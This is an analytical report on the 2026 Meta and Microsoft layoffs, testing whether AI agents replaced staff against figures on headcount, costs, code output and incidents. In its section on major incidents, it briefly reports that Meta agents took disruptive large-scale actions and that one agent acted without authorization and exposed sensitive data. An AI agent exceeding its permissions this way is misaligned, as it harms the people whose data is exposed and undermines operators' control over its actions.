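Xbox's problems were mostly its own. Asha Sharma, who had taken over the division earlier in the year, told staff that "our business today is not healthy" and that its profit margins were a third to a tenth of those at comparable companies. Ramel (2026) reports in *Microsoft Restructures Workforce, Eliminates About 4,800 Positions* that Xbox's platform teams were 40% larger than at the start of the current console generation, although players and playing time had declined, and that work in some places passed through as many as 14 layers of management. Sharma planned to reduce the number of layers to five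 at most.

This is the best evidence at either company for the over-hiring explanation, because Sharma compared the size of the teams with the demand for their work. AI may still have hurt Xbox indirectly, since data centers compete with consoles for memory chips and Sharma complained about the soaring cost of console components.

AI played a more direct part in the Commercial cuts. Coleman said they built on the launch of Microsoft Frontier Company, a new business announced on July 2. Microsoft was investing $2.5 billion in the business, which was to place 6,000 engineers and industry experts with customers to build AI systems for them. If each role cost $400,000 a year, eliminating all 4,800 roles would save $1.9 billion a year, less than that investment.

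Microsoft seems to have decided that selling AI to businesses requires more engineers and fewer people in some of its older sales and consulting roles. If so, AI changed which employees the company needed without taking over anyone's work. Coleman said Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year, including 500 that month, but she didn't say how many went to Frontier Company.

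### "Not being replaced by AI"

Coleman wrote that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI". She went on to say that AI was changing how work gets done and that Microsoft could now automate some everyday tasks. She hadn't addressed AI directly in the quoted parts of her April memo.

Both statements can be true. AI might take over a few tasks in many jobs without being able to do any whole job, and that could still reduce the number of people a company needs. If AI saves each member of a 20-person team 5% of their time, 19 people can do the same work. Colleagues, rather than an AI system, take over the work of the person who leaves, but the job might have survived without AI. Coleman's denial doesn't rule this out.

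The denial is more convincing for Xbox, where Sharma gave detailed business reasons for cutting jobs. It is harder to check for the Commercial jobs because Microsoft didn't publish a breakdown. The denial also covered only the roles eliminated that day, which leaves open whether AI had influenced the buyout.

Coleman also did not deny that Microsoft was cutting jobs to help pay for AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in a comment quoted by Forkast that the company had been "managing down its workforce" for that purpose. Coleman wrote about aligning "investment, people, and energy" with the company's priorities, which is compatible with Luria's view but much vaguer than Gale's statement that Meta's layoffs would "offset" its investments. Luria's explanation fits the Commercial cuts better than the Xbox ones, because Xbox's margins were so poor that it might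 have cut jobs even if Microsoft had no data centers to build.

### Did the buyout make the layoffs smaller?

Business Insider reported that the July round was smaller than the previous year's partly because of the buyout, according to Barth. GeekWire and Windows Central also said the buyout had reduced the number of layoffs. Barth suggests that Microsoft waited to see how many people would accept, then laid off as many others as it still wanted to remove.

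The buyout may have reduced the July 2026 layoffs. Microsoft knew the take-up by June 8 and had four weeks to adjust its plans, and Coleman mentioned the buyout in a passage about reducing the need to eliminate jobs. But the buyout probably explains only part of the difference from the previous year. Microsoft laid off about 9,100 people in July 2025 and 4,800 a year later, a drop of 4,300. Even if every person who took the buyout spared someone else from a layoff, that would account for no more than 3,000 of the drop.

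The real effect was probably smaller, because the two programs reached different people. When a Windows engineer retires, Microsoft still has more salespeople than it thinks it needs, and sales staff on incentive plans couldn't take the buyout. The offer was also limited to the US, while the layoffs were worldwide.

The buyout may have done more to prevent layoffs in other parts of the company. Corporate departments and engineering teams outside Xbox largely escaped the July layoffs. This may be because enough of their older staff had already volunteered to leave, or because Microsoft had only ever planned to cut Commercial and Xbox.

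Coleman left open the possibility of more cuts after July. She wrote that Microsoft was "still early on this journey", that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes, and that the company would continue to explore programs like the buyout.

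## May to August 2026: Meta cancels its second round of layoffs

Meta had already called off its own next round of layoffs when Microsoft warned in July that more cuts might follow. TechSpot reports that Zuckerberg met senior executives on the night of May 19 and stopped the planning for layoffs in November. At the time, employees in California were hours away from receiving emails telling them whether they still had jobs, and staff in Singapore had probably received theirs. The November layoffs would have been the second of two waves executives had been planning since January.

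*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* relies on one internal document as evidence of the cancellation, which Meta later confirmed. According to Arise News, Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, and Meta declined to make him available for comment.

### Three problems Meta had by May 19

Reuters reported that, as of that night, employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for, and some investors were asking what the company had to show for its AI spending. Reuters didn't claim that any of these made Zuckerberg cancel the second wave.

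Other reports were less careful. The introduction to Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* describes the revolt and the disappointing gains as "leading Zuckerberg to scrap" the second wave. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work with AI* (2026) blames technology that "did not deliver", though it also notes that Reuters couldn't find the reason. The title of Tina's *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (2026) translates as "Meta spent a whole year proving that agents can't replace employees".

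If Zuckerberg canceled the second round because agents couldn't do the work, agents probably weren't already doing the work of the 8,000 people he laid off the next morning. But that depends on what Meta's internal figures measured and whether he could have seen them by May 19.

### More code, but not as many new features

Bosworth, the technology chief, wrote in a post in early June that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%.

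The two figures count different things. An engineer who speeds up an internal testing system changes the code without giving users a new feature, and agents can inflate the number of code changes by splitting one job into many small ones. Tina treats the second figure as the useful part of the first and concludes that most of the new code was noise. The gap is good evidence that the volume of code is a poor measure of output, but it doesn't show how much of the code was useless.

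A 36% rise in features is also large. Meta's headcount had grown by only about 1% in the year to March, so most of the rise came from more output per person. It is close to the 30% gain per engineer that Li had reported in January. AI may not account for all of the increase, and features vary in size, but the figure does not show that agents were useless.

The gain in output was still far too small for Project OT's 60% cuts, which required each remaining person to produce 2.5 times as much. Meta had 3.2 times as many internal code changes as a year earlier, but only 1.36 times as many new features. An executive who judged productivity by code changes could have thought the 60% cuts were safe. Based on the increase in features, Meta could have cut its product teams by about 26% if it was willing to stop increasing the number of features it shipped each year.

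Layoffs and transfers probably don't explain much of the gap. Bosworth posted the figures about two weeks after the layoffs, so if they cover several months, most of that period was before the teams shrank. The layoffs and transfers would matter more if he was comparing a single month, such as May, with the same month a year earlier. By the end of May, they had reduced some engineering units by as much as 30%, according to TechSpot. Features also take time to build, so some of the spring's code may not have reached users yet.

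### Major incidents and the time spent on them

Internal posts also showed that major technical and security incidents had risen 40% from the previous year. These included service disruptions and possible data leaks. The time employees spent dealing with them had risen 70%. Meta declined to comment on the figures.

The table applies the percentages to made-up starting numbers, assuming that all of them cover the same period.

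| | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal code changes | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| New or upgraded features | 100 | 136 |
| Major incidents | 10 | 14 |
| Staff hours spent on incidents | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Hours per incident | 100 | 121 |

Incidents rose about as fast as features and much more slowly than code changes. That is roughly what we would expect if Meta was shipping more and each change carried a similar or lower risk. Each incident also took about 21% longer to resolve, which is more worrying.

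Repairs may have taken longer because agents caused bigger or stranger failures, or because the people who knew how to fix the systems had left. Gergely Orosz favors the second explanation and links it to low morale and a string of embarrassing outages.

Some of the trouble started too early for that, however. In March, infrastructure teams warned of "reliability warning signs" linked to the growth in AI-generated code. According to an April post, agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". A person who makes a bad change to one system may notice before touching the next, but an agent with broad access can repeat the mistake across thousands of systems.

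The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records a serious incident in March, two months before the mass layoffs, in which an agent at Meta acted without authorization and exposed sensitive data.

Agents were therefore causing some serious incidents before the teams shrank in May, but Orosz's explanation could still be right about what happened afterwards. If total repair time rose 70% while a team lost 30% of its staff, each remaining person would spend 2.4 times as long on incidents as before. The 40% and 70% can't be divided between the two causes, because neither figure has a known date and Meta hasn't published how many incidents involved agents.

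### The Instagram account takeovers

The failure outsiders noticed most was the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool, which didn't properly check that the person asking for access owned the account. Reuters dates the attacks to June, while Orosz dates the takeover of the Obama White House account to May 30.

A security brief by Tech Jack Solutions (2026) dates the exposure from April 17 to May 31. The layoffs cannot have created the weakness, which began more than a month earlier, but the loss of security staff may have made it harder to spot.

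This case also has little bearing on whether agents could do an engineer's job. Meta had given a customer support tool power over people's accounts without adequate checks, and a human support worker with the same power and instructions might have fallen for the same trick. It does show that a company can put AI in charge of a task before making the system safe enough.

### The fall in staff morale

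The share of favorable answers in Pulse, Meta's half-yearly staff survey, fell from 74% to 55%. The survey measures how employees feel about the company, so it can't show whether AI agents worked. Employees may be unhappy because they think AI will fail and leave them to fix the problems, or because they think it will succeed and take their jobs.

They had plenty of other reasons to be unhappy, including the layoffs, the forced transfers and the software that tracked their keystrokes. The Next Web reports that staff replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, presumably a reference to "the elephant in the room", and that efforts to organize a union or other labor group accelerated.

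Bosworth agreed that morale was dreadful. In June he compared it with the period after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the public learned that a political consultancy had harvested Facebook users' data, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Own CTO Says Worker Morale Has Hit a Historic Low*. *Meta CTO Flags Employee Morale Concerns After Recent Layoffs* (Ashraf, 2026) reports that in a June 15 memo he acknowledged shortcomings in how Meta had handled the restructuring. He promised better communication and clearer career paths. Meta was also increasing its budgets for snacks and events, according to The Dallas Express' *Meta CTO Admits Morale Near Worst in 20 Years*.

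Low morale could have affected the other figures too. Unhappy engineers may review code less carefully or take longer over repairs, but Reuters reported no measurement of this effect.

### What Zuckerberg could have known on May 19

Several of the figures that people now cite as reasons for the cancellation may not have existed when Zuckerberg made the decision.

| Evidence | Date | Available by May 19? |
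|---|---|---|
| Warnings about reliability from infrastructure teams | March | Yes |
| Data exposure involving an AI agent | March | Yes |
| Post about "disruptive actions" by agents | April | Yes |
| Petition against the tracking software | More than 1,000 signatures by the layoffs | Yes |
| Code changes up 220%, features up 36% | Early June | Not in this post, though he may have seen earlier data |
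| Incidents up 40%, repair time up 70% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Favorable survey answers down to 55% | Half-yearly survey, exact date unknown | Unknown |
| Takeover of the White House account | May 30 | No |

Reuters wrote that internal data pointed to disappointing gains "by then", and executives at Meta can presumably see productivity figures before Bosworth posts them. So Zuckerberg may well have known that features were lagging behind code. But the evidence firmly dated before May 19 is mostly about reliability and staff anger.

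The timing makes staff anger the more likely immediate reason. The second wave was still six months away, so if Zuckerberg merely doubted that agents would be ready by November, he could have kept planning and decided in the autumn, when he would have known much more. Canceling in May let him tell staff in a memo the next day that he didn't expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which he could hardly have written honestly while his executives were planning some. According to TechSpot, he also said in the memo that Meta needed to give employees more stability.

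Doubts about agents may still have made the decision easier. If he had been sure agents would soon do the work of thousands of people, he might have put up with a few more months of anger.

Pressure from investors is a weaker explanation, because investors worried about Meta's AI spending would normally want the company to save more on staff, and the cancellation meant it saved less. A second wave of nearly 12,000 people, the size implied by the human resources projection, would have saved about $4.8 billion a year at $400,000 per person, about 50% more than the May layoffs.

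Although Meta wanted to offset its AI investments, Zuckerberg gave up the expected savings without lowering the company's forecast for AI spending, which counts somewhat against the funding explanation. People familiar with the planning told Reuters that some of the savings would have gone to large pay packages for top performers, especially AI engineers, rather than to data centers. One internal tool for identifying "Irreplaceable Talent" had a category for a hypothetical "10X Performer".

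### Zuckerberg's June memo

On June 12, Zuckerberg told staff that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". Paul reported for Reuters that Zuckerberg blamed the complexity of the changes and promised as much stability as possible. *Zuckerberg Admits to 'Mistakes' in AI Transition in Internal Memo* (Jo, 2026) lists overly aggressive reassignments among the mistakes he admitted.

As remedies, he said managers would have fewer people to look after, teams would get more money for social events, and Meta would hold a company-wide hackathon in July. Meta would also try to find new roles for employees, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*.

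In a less noticed passage about the transfers, he wrote that creating new roles had let Meta shrink its teams, knowing that it could "transfer some people back" if this went wrong in some places (Dunham, 2026, *‘We’ve made mistakes’*). In other words, the transfers were partly a precaution, because Meta could return an engineer from AI training to an old team within days, but would have to persuade someone it had laid off to come back, or hire someone new.

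A company that knew which jobs AI had taken over wouldn't need this insurance. The passage therefore supports the explanation that managers cut teams based on what they expected AI to do later. It may also help explain why Zuckerberg could forgo a second wave, since Meta had already made many teams much smaller by moving people.

### The July town hall

Zuckerberg was more direct about the technology at a staff meeting on July 2, saying that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. Paul and Rozen, who heard a recording for Reuters, report that he also said the company's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", that the reorganization hadn't been as "clean" as it could have been, and that executives had misjudged its timing.

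He said they had hurried because Meta's "top people" worried in January and February that the company wouldn't adapt fast enough. Executives were "super optimistic" at the time about tools such as Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

This is the best evidence from Zuckerberg himself that Meta reorganized in anticipation of better AI. In the winter, he planned for faster progress than he had seen by the summer. It's also evidence against the simplest form of the replacement explanation, because if agents had already taken over the work at Meta, he would have had less reason to complain about their progress.

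His remark was narrower than some of the coverage implied. Technology can keep improving without accelerating, and Bosworth's figures suggest Meta's engineers were benefiting from it. It also isn't clear whose agents Zuckerberg meant. Wheatley (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing...*, thinks he meant Meta's own and notes that the shopping agents he had promoted to investors in January still hadn't appeared on Facebook or Instagram. But a delayed shopping agent has no obvious connection to how many engineers Meta needs, and the mention of Claude Code suggests he was also thinking of other companies' tools.

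Zuckerberg expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027. He did not say how staff could judge whether that had happened. More features, fewer incidents and better advertising sales could all count as benefits.

In the remarks Reuters reported, he didn't say that slow progress had made him cancel the November layoffs. Most employees didn't know how far the planning for a second wave had gone, so he had no need to bring it up. The four months he described began in early March, so he could have noticed the problem before May 19, but he didn't say when he noticed it. He admitted mistakes in timing and execution, but he didn't say that laying off 8,000 people had been wrong or offer to rehire them.

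At the same meeting, Bosworth said employees could choose whether to take part if Meta resumed the tracking program it had paused in June.

### Meta's own account

In August, Meta described the episode as routine planning that "ultimately resulted in moving thousands of employees to do priority work".

That sentence mentions the people Meta moved but leaves out the 8,000 it laid off. Meta also didn't explain why it stopped planning for November. "Scenarios" is a fair word for the 60% cuts, but it fits the second wave less well, because that wave had a planned month in internal documents and Zuckerberg had to step in to stop it.

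Meta's public message had changed by then. It was running advertisements about "betting on people", and Zuckerberg had published a 6,500-word essay predicting an abundance of jobs. But he hadn't given up the idea behind Project OT. "Company sizes may shrink," he wrote, as they had when technology companies took over from industrial giants. Reuters couldn't determine whether Meta still planned to restructure its workforce further, Politis reports.

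## July to December 2026: staffing, spending and profit after the cuts

Meta's costs kept rising after the layoffs. Most of the people it laid off in May began to leave the payroll in July, but Meta (2026) reported in October that its costs and expenses from July to September were $51.6 billion, up 68% from a year earlier. A legal settlement accounted for almost half of the increase. Without it, costs would have risen 36%, while revenue rose 26%.

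Microsoft had slightly fewer employees in June 2026 than a year before, and its costs rose about as fast as its revenue.

| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meta headcount | 77,986 (March 31, 2026) | 75,472 (June 30, 2026), or about 67,500 without the people laid off in May |
| Meta costs and expenses | $30.7 billion (July–September 2025) | $51.6 billion (July–September 2026), or $41.7 billion without the settlement |
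| Meta operating margin | 40% (July–September 2025) | 20% (July–September 2026), or 35% without the settlement |
| Meta capital expenditure | $19.4 billion (July–September 2025) | $34.9 billion (July–September 2026) |
| Meta free cash flow | $10.6 billion (July–September 2025) | –$2.1 billion (July–September 2026) |
| Microsoft headcount | 228,000 (June 30, 2025) | 223,000 (June 30, 2026) |
| Microsoft US headcount | 125,000 (June 30, 2025) | 121,000 (June 30, 2026) |
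| Microsoft operating margin | about 45% (April–June 2025) | 45% (April–June 2026) |
| Microsoft capital expenditure | $64.6 billion (fiscal 2025) | about $190 billion (April forecast for calendar 2026, including finance leases) |

Meta's year-earlier costs, capital expenditure and free cash flow come from Meta (2025). Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) has the latest cash figures.

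### Meta's headcount fell by more than the layoffs

Meta said its June headcount of 75,472 still included about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs, most of whom would drop out of the count by the end of September. Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees, almost the same as the 67,317 it had at the end of 2023, after its first two rounds of mass layoffs.

Headcount also fell by about 2,500 between March and June, up from a fall of about 900 in the previous quarter, even though the people laid off in May were still counted. Some of the 2,500 had probably been laid off earlier in the year, with notice periods that ended in the spring, and others resigned. Meta publishes only its total headcount, so the numbers of resignations, hires and rehires aren't known.

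Meta's workforce shrank by about 11,400 people, or 14%, from December 2025 to June 2026, if the June figure excludes everyone laid off in May. During planning for Project OT, a human resources executive had projected a reduction of at least about 25%. Meta therefore got more than halfway to that figure without the November wave, although any hiring since June would have offset some of the reduction.

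### Where Microsoft's headcount fell

Microsoft's headcount fell by 5,000, including 4,000 in the US, in the year to June 30, 2026, before the buyout took effect.

The July 2025 layoffs, which fell within that year, removed about 9,100 people. The total fell by only 5,000, so Microsoft must have hired about 4,000 more people than it lost for other reasons. The staffing section of its annual report doesn't include how many people it hired or whether any of them had worked there before.

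Product research and development shrank the most, from 80,000 to 77,000 employees, according to Microsoft. Sales and marketing went from 44,000 to 43,000, and everyone else from 104,000 to 103,000. The larger drop in research and development is only weak evidence that AI coding tools were letting Microsoft manage with fewer programmers. The figures are rounded to the nearest thousand, and the July 2025 layoffs also hit Xbox, whose game developers presumably count as research and development staff.

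After June, about 2,700 people left Microsoft through the buyout, and the company cut another 4,800 roles. That would bring its headcount to around 215,500 if it hired only enough people to replace other departures. It may have hired more to staff its new Frontier Company.

### Why Meta's costs didn't fall

Meta's results for April to June give the clearest view of what was pushing up its costs, which rose by about $15 billion, or 55%, from a year earlier. The results don't show any savings from the layoffs because Meta was still paying most of the people who were leaving.

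| What rose | Increase from April–June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Employees' stock awards | $2.8 billion |
| Legal charges | $2.4 billion |
| Depreciation and amortization | $2.0 billion |
| Severance for the May layoffs | $1.2 billion |
| Everything else | $6.5 billion |

The breakdown is approximate. It treats both one-time charges as entirely new, and some of the severance may have been in stock. The legal charge and severance account for less than a quarter of the jump in costs, although PPC Land (2026) puts them first among the reasons for it, ahead of infrastructure and pay for AI hires.

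Stock awards and depreciation together cost Meta $4.8 billion more than a year earlier, six times the $0.8 billion the layoffs would save each quarter.

Without depreciation and the legal and severance charges, Meta's running costs still rose 41%, so depreciation was not yet the main problem. Spending on research and development, which includes engineers' pay and much of the cost of developing AI models, rose by $8.7 billion, or 67%. Meta doesn't say how much of that was pay and how much was computing.

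Depreciation will reduce Meta's profit more later. Depreciation and amortization came to only $6.4 billion from April to June, while capital expenditure was $31.1 billion. The book value of Meta's property and equipment rose by $49 billion in the first half of the year.

The savings began in the July to September quarter. If all 8,000 people had left the payroll on July 22, the date in Meta's California and Washington notices, Meta would have saved about $0.6 billion by the end of September. Apart from the settlement, its costs rose by $11.0 billion from a year earlier. Without the layoffs they would have risen by about $11.6 billion, so the cuts removed roughly 5% of the increase. Meta may have saved a similar amount by not filling the 6,000 open roles, if it would otherwise have filled them all.

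AI hiring, pay and infrastructure therefore cost Meta several times what it saved from the layoffs. The layoffs did "offset" some of this spending, as Gale had put it, because Meta's costs would have been higher without them. But its total costs alone don't show that it had just laid off a tenth of its staff.

### Meta's legal costs

In August, Meta settled with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, and recorded a $9.89 billion charge. Operating income fell 37% from a year earlier to $13.0 billion, but without the charge it would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion.

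That charge equals about three years of savings from the layoffs. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) also reports that on October 21, hours before the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, the penalty would equal nearly eight years of the savings.

The legal charges may also cause Meta to miss a profit forecast that gave it a reason to cut jobs. In July, it still expected its 2026 operating income to be higher than in 2025. After nine months, operating income was $3.9 billion lower than in the same period of 2025, but it would have been about $8 billion higher without this year's legal charges. Meta would need to make up the $3.9 billion between October and December, and laying off 8,000 people saves less than $1 billion in that time.

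### How Meta was paying for its data centers

Free cash flow turned negative because capital expenditure grew more than cash from operations. Meta's operations generated about $32.8 billion in cash from July to September, $2.8 billion more than a year before, while its capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion. Little of the money Meta will pay the states is likely to have left the company by September, since Gerut reports that the payments will total about $18 billion over the next decade, partly depending on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

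The gap is likely to widen. In October Meta again raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure, making the range $135–145 billion. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months. Its operations would have to generate 50% more cash than in the previous quarter to cover even the lower figure. But Meta might spend less than it forecast. Its July to September spending was well below the $41 billion investors had expected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

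To fill the gap, Meta raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt between April and June, which took the total to $83.7 billion. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026 and held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

In October Meta announced that it would issue a new class of non-voting stock, Class C, in January 2027. Xinhua reports that the stock is meant to support investment, acquisitions and employee pay. The plan may have as much to do with Zuckerberg's control of Meta as with money. The Straits Times explains that existing shareholders will get one Class C share for each share they own, so Zuckerberg could sell some of his Class C shares to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires without losing votes.

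Investors were more forgiving in October than in July. Meta's shares fell 4.2% in after-hours trading when it reported its April to June results, according to Fortune (2026), though free cash flow for that quarter was still positive, at $784 million. In October Meta reported negative free cash flow, and its shares rose more than 5%. Gerut thinks investors were focusing on revenue growth and the popularity of Meta's new AI tools. If she's right, Meta could best reassure them about its AI spending by showing results from it, which the layoffs couldn't do.

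She also cites Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, an S&P Global unit that collects analysts' forecasts. Otto expected capital expenditure across the technology industry to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grows nearly that fast, the savings from the 8,000 layoffs will offset an even smaller share of it.

### Microsoft's profit margin held

Microsoft's revenue and operating income for April to June both rose 18% from a year earlier, to $90.0 billion and $40.6 billion, according to Microsoft (2026). Its operating margin therefore stayed at about 45%. Its costs, including the direct costs of its products and services, rose by about $7.5 billion, to $49.4 billion.

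Those costs include the one-time charge for the buyout but predate any savings from it. From July, 2,700 departures would save roughly $0.3 billion a quarter, at $400,000 a year each. Microsoft's costs had been growing by about 25 times that amount. Hood, the finance chief, had forecast slower growth in operating expenses, with fewer people, but never a fall.

Microsoft's revenue was growing as fast as its costs, whereas Meta's margin would have dropped from 40% to 35% even without the settlement. This makes it harder to argue that Microsoft needed savings on staff to protect its profit, although those savings may partly explain why its margin held.

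### Resignations and pay at Meta

Gergely Orosz wrote in September that the restructuring had left Meta with low morale and a "mercenary" culture. He had already described senior engineers resigning despite large stock grants. Meta's headcount fell by 2,500 while it still included the laid-off staff. A wave of resignations could explain that fall, but earlier layoffs and slower hiring could also account for most of it.

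Meta's spending on stock awards also fits his account. It reached $7.7 billion from April to June, up 58% from a year earlier, while headcount fell 1%, so spending per employee rose about 60%. Some of the money presumably went to people Meta was afraid of losing. The total also includes awards to AI researchers hired on enormous pay packages, and Meta doesn't report the two groups separately.

By August, Meta was advertising that it was "betting on people", and Zuckerberg had published his essay predicting an abundance of jobs. The slogan is accurate in one sense, because Meta was spending much more on each person it kept, but it sounds strange from a company that had just laid off 8,000 people.

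The essay is easier to reconcile with the layoffs, because Zuckerberg wrote in it that companies may shrink but total employment can still grow if there are enough new companies. Meta's figures can support only the first part of that prediction. They show one large company shrinking while its revenue grows, but they don't show whether the people who left found work elsewhere.

### Further cuts by early December

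Zuckerberg told staff in May that he didn't expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026, and none had been reported by early December. Smaller cuts in individual divisions were still possible.

Reality Labs is the most obvious candidate for further job cuts. The division lost $4.6 billion from April to June, more than the May layoffs save in a year. Gerut reports that Meta plans to move investment from Reality Labs to AI, and Zuckerberg told investors in October that he expected the division's results to improve. Selling more smart glasses could improve them, but cutting staff would be quicker.

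In July Zuckerberg had also told staff to expect more significant benefits from AI within three to six months. By October Meta had released Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, and said 10 million people in the US and Canada were using Muse. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said. These are signs that Meta's AI products were improving, but not evidence that its agents could do the work of the people it had laid off, which Project OT had depended on.

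In October, Microsoft offered another voluntary exit, this time to about 60,000 employees, according to Millward, or 27% of its June headcount. Coleman had called the April buyout a "one-time" program. The October offer went to nearly seven times as many people, so it almost certainly included many who were far from retirement.

If people accept the offer at the 3–5% rate of similar programs at other large technology companies, 1,800 to 3,000 will leave. That is much more likely for such a broad offer than the April rate of 30%, which would mean 18,000 departures, more than twice as many people as Meta laid off in May.
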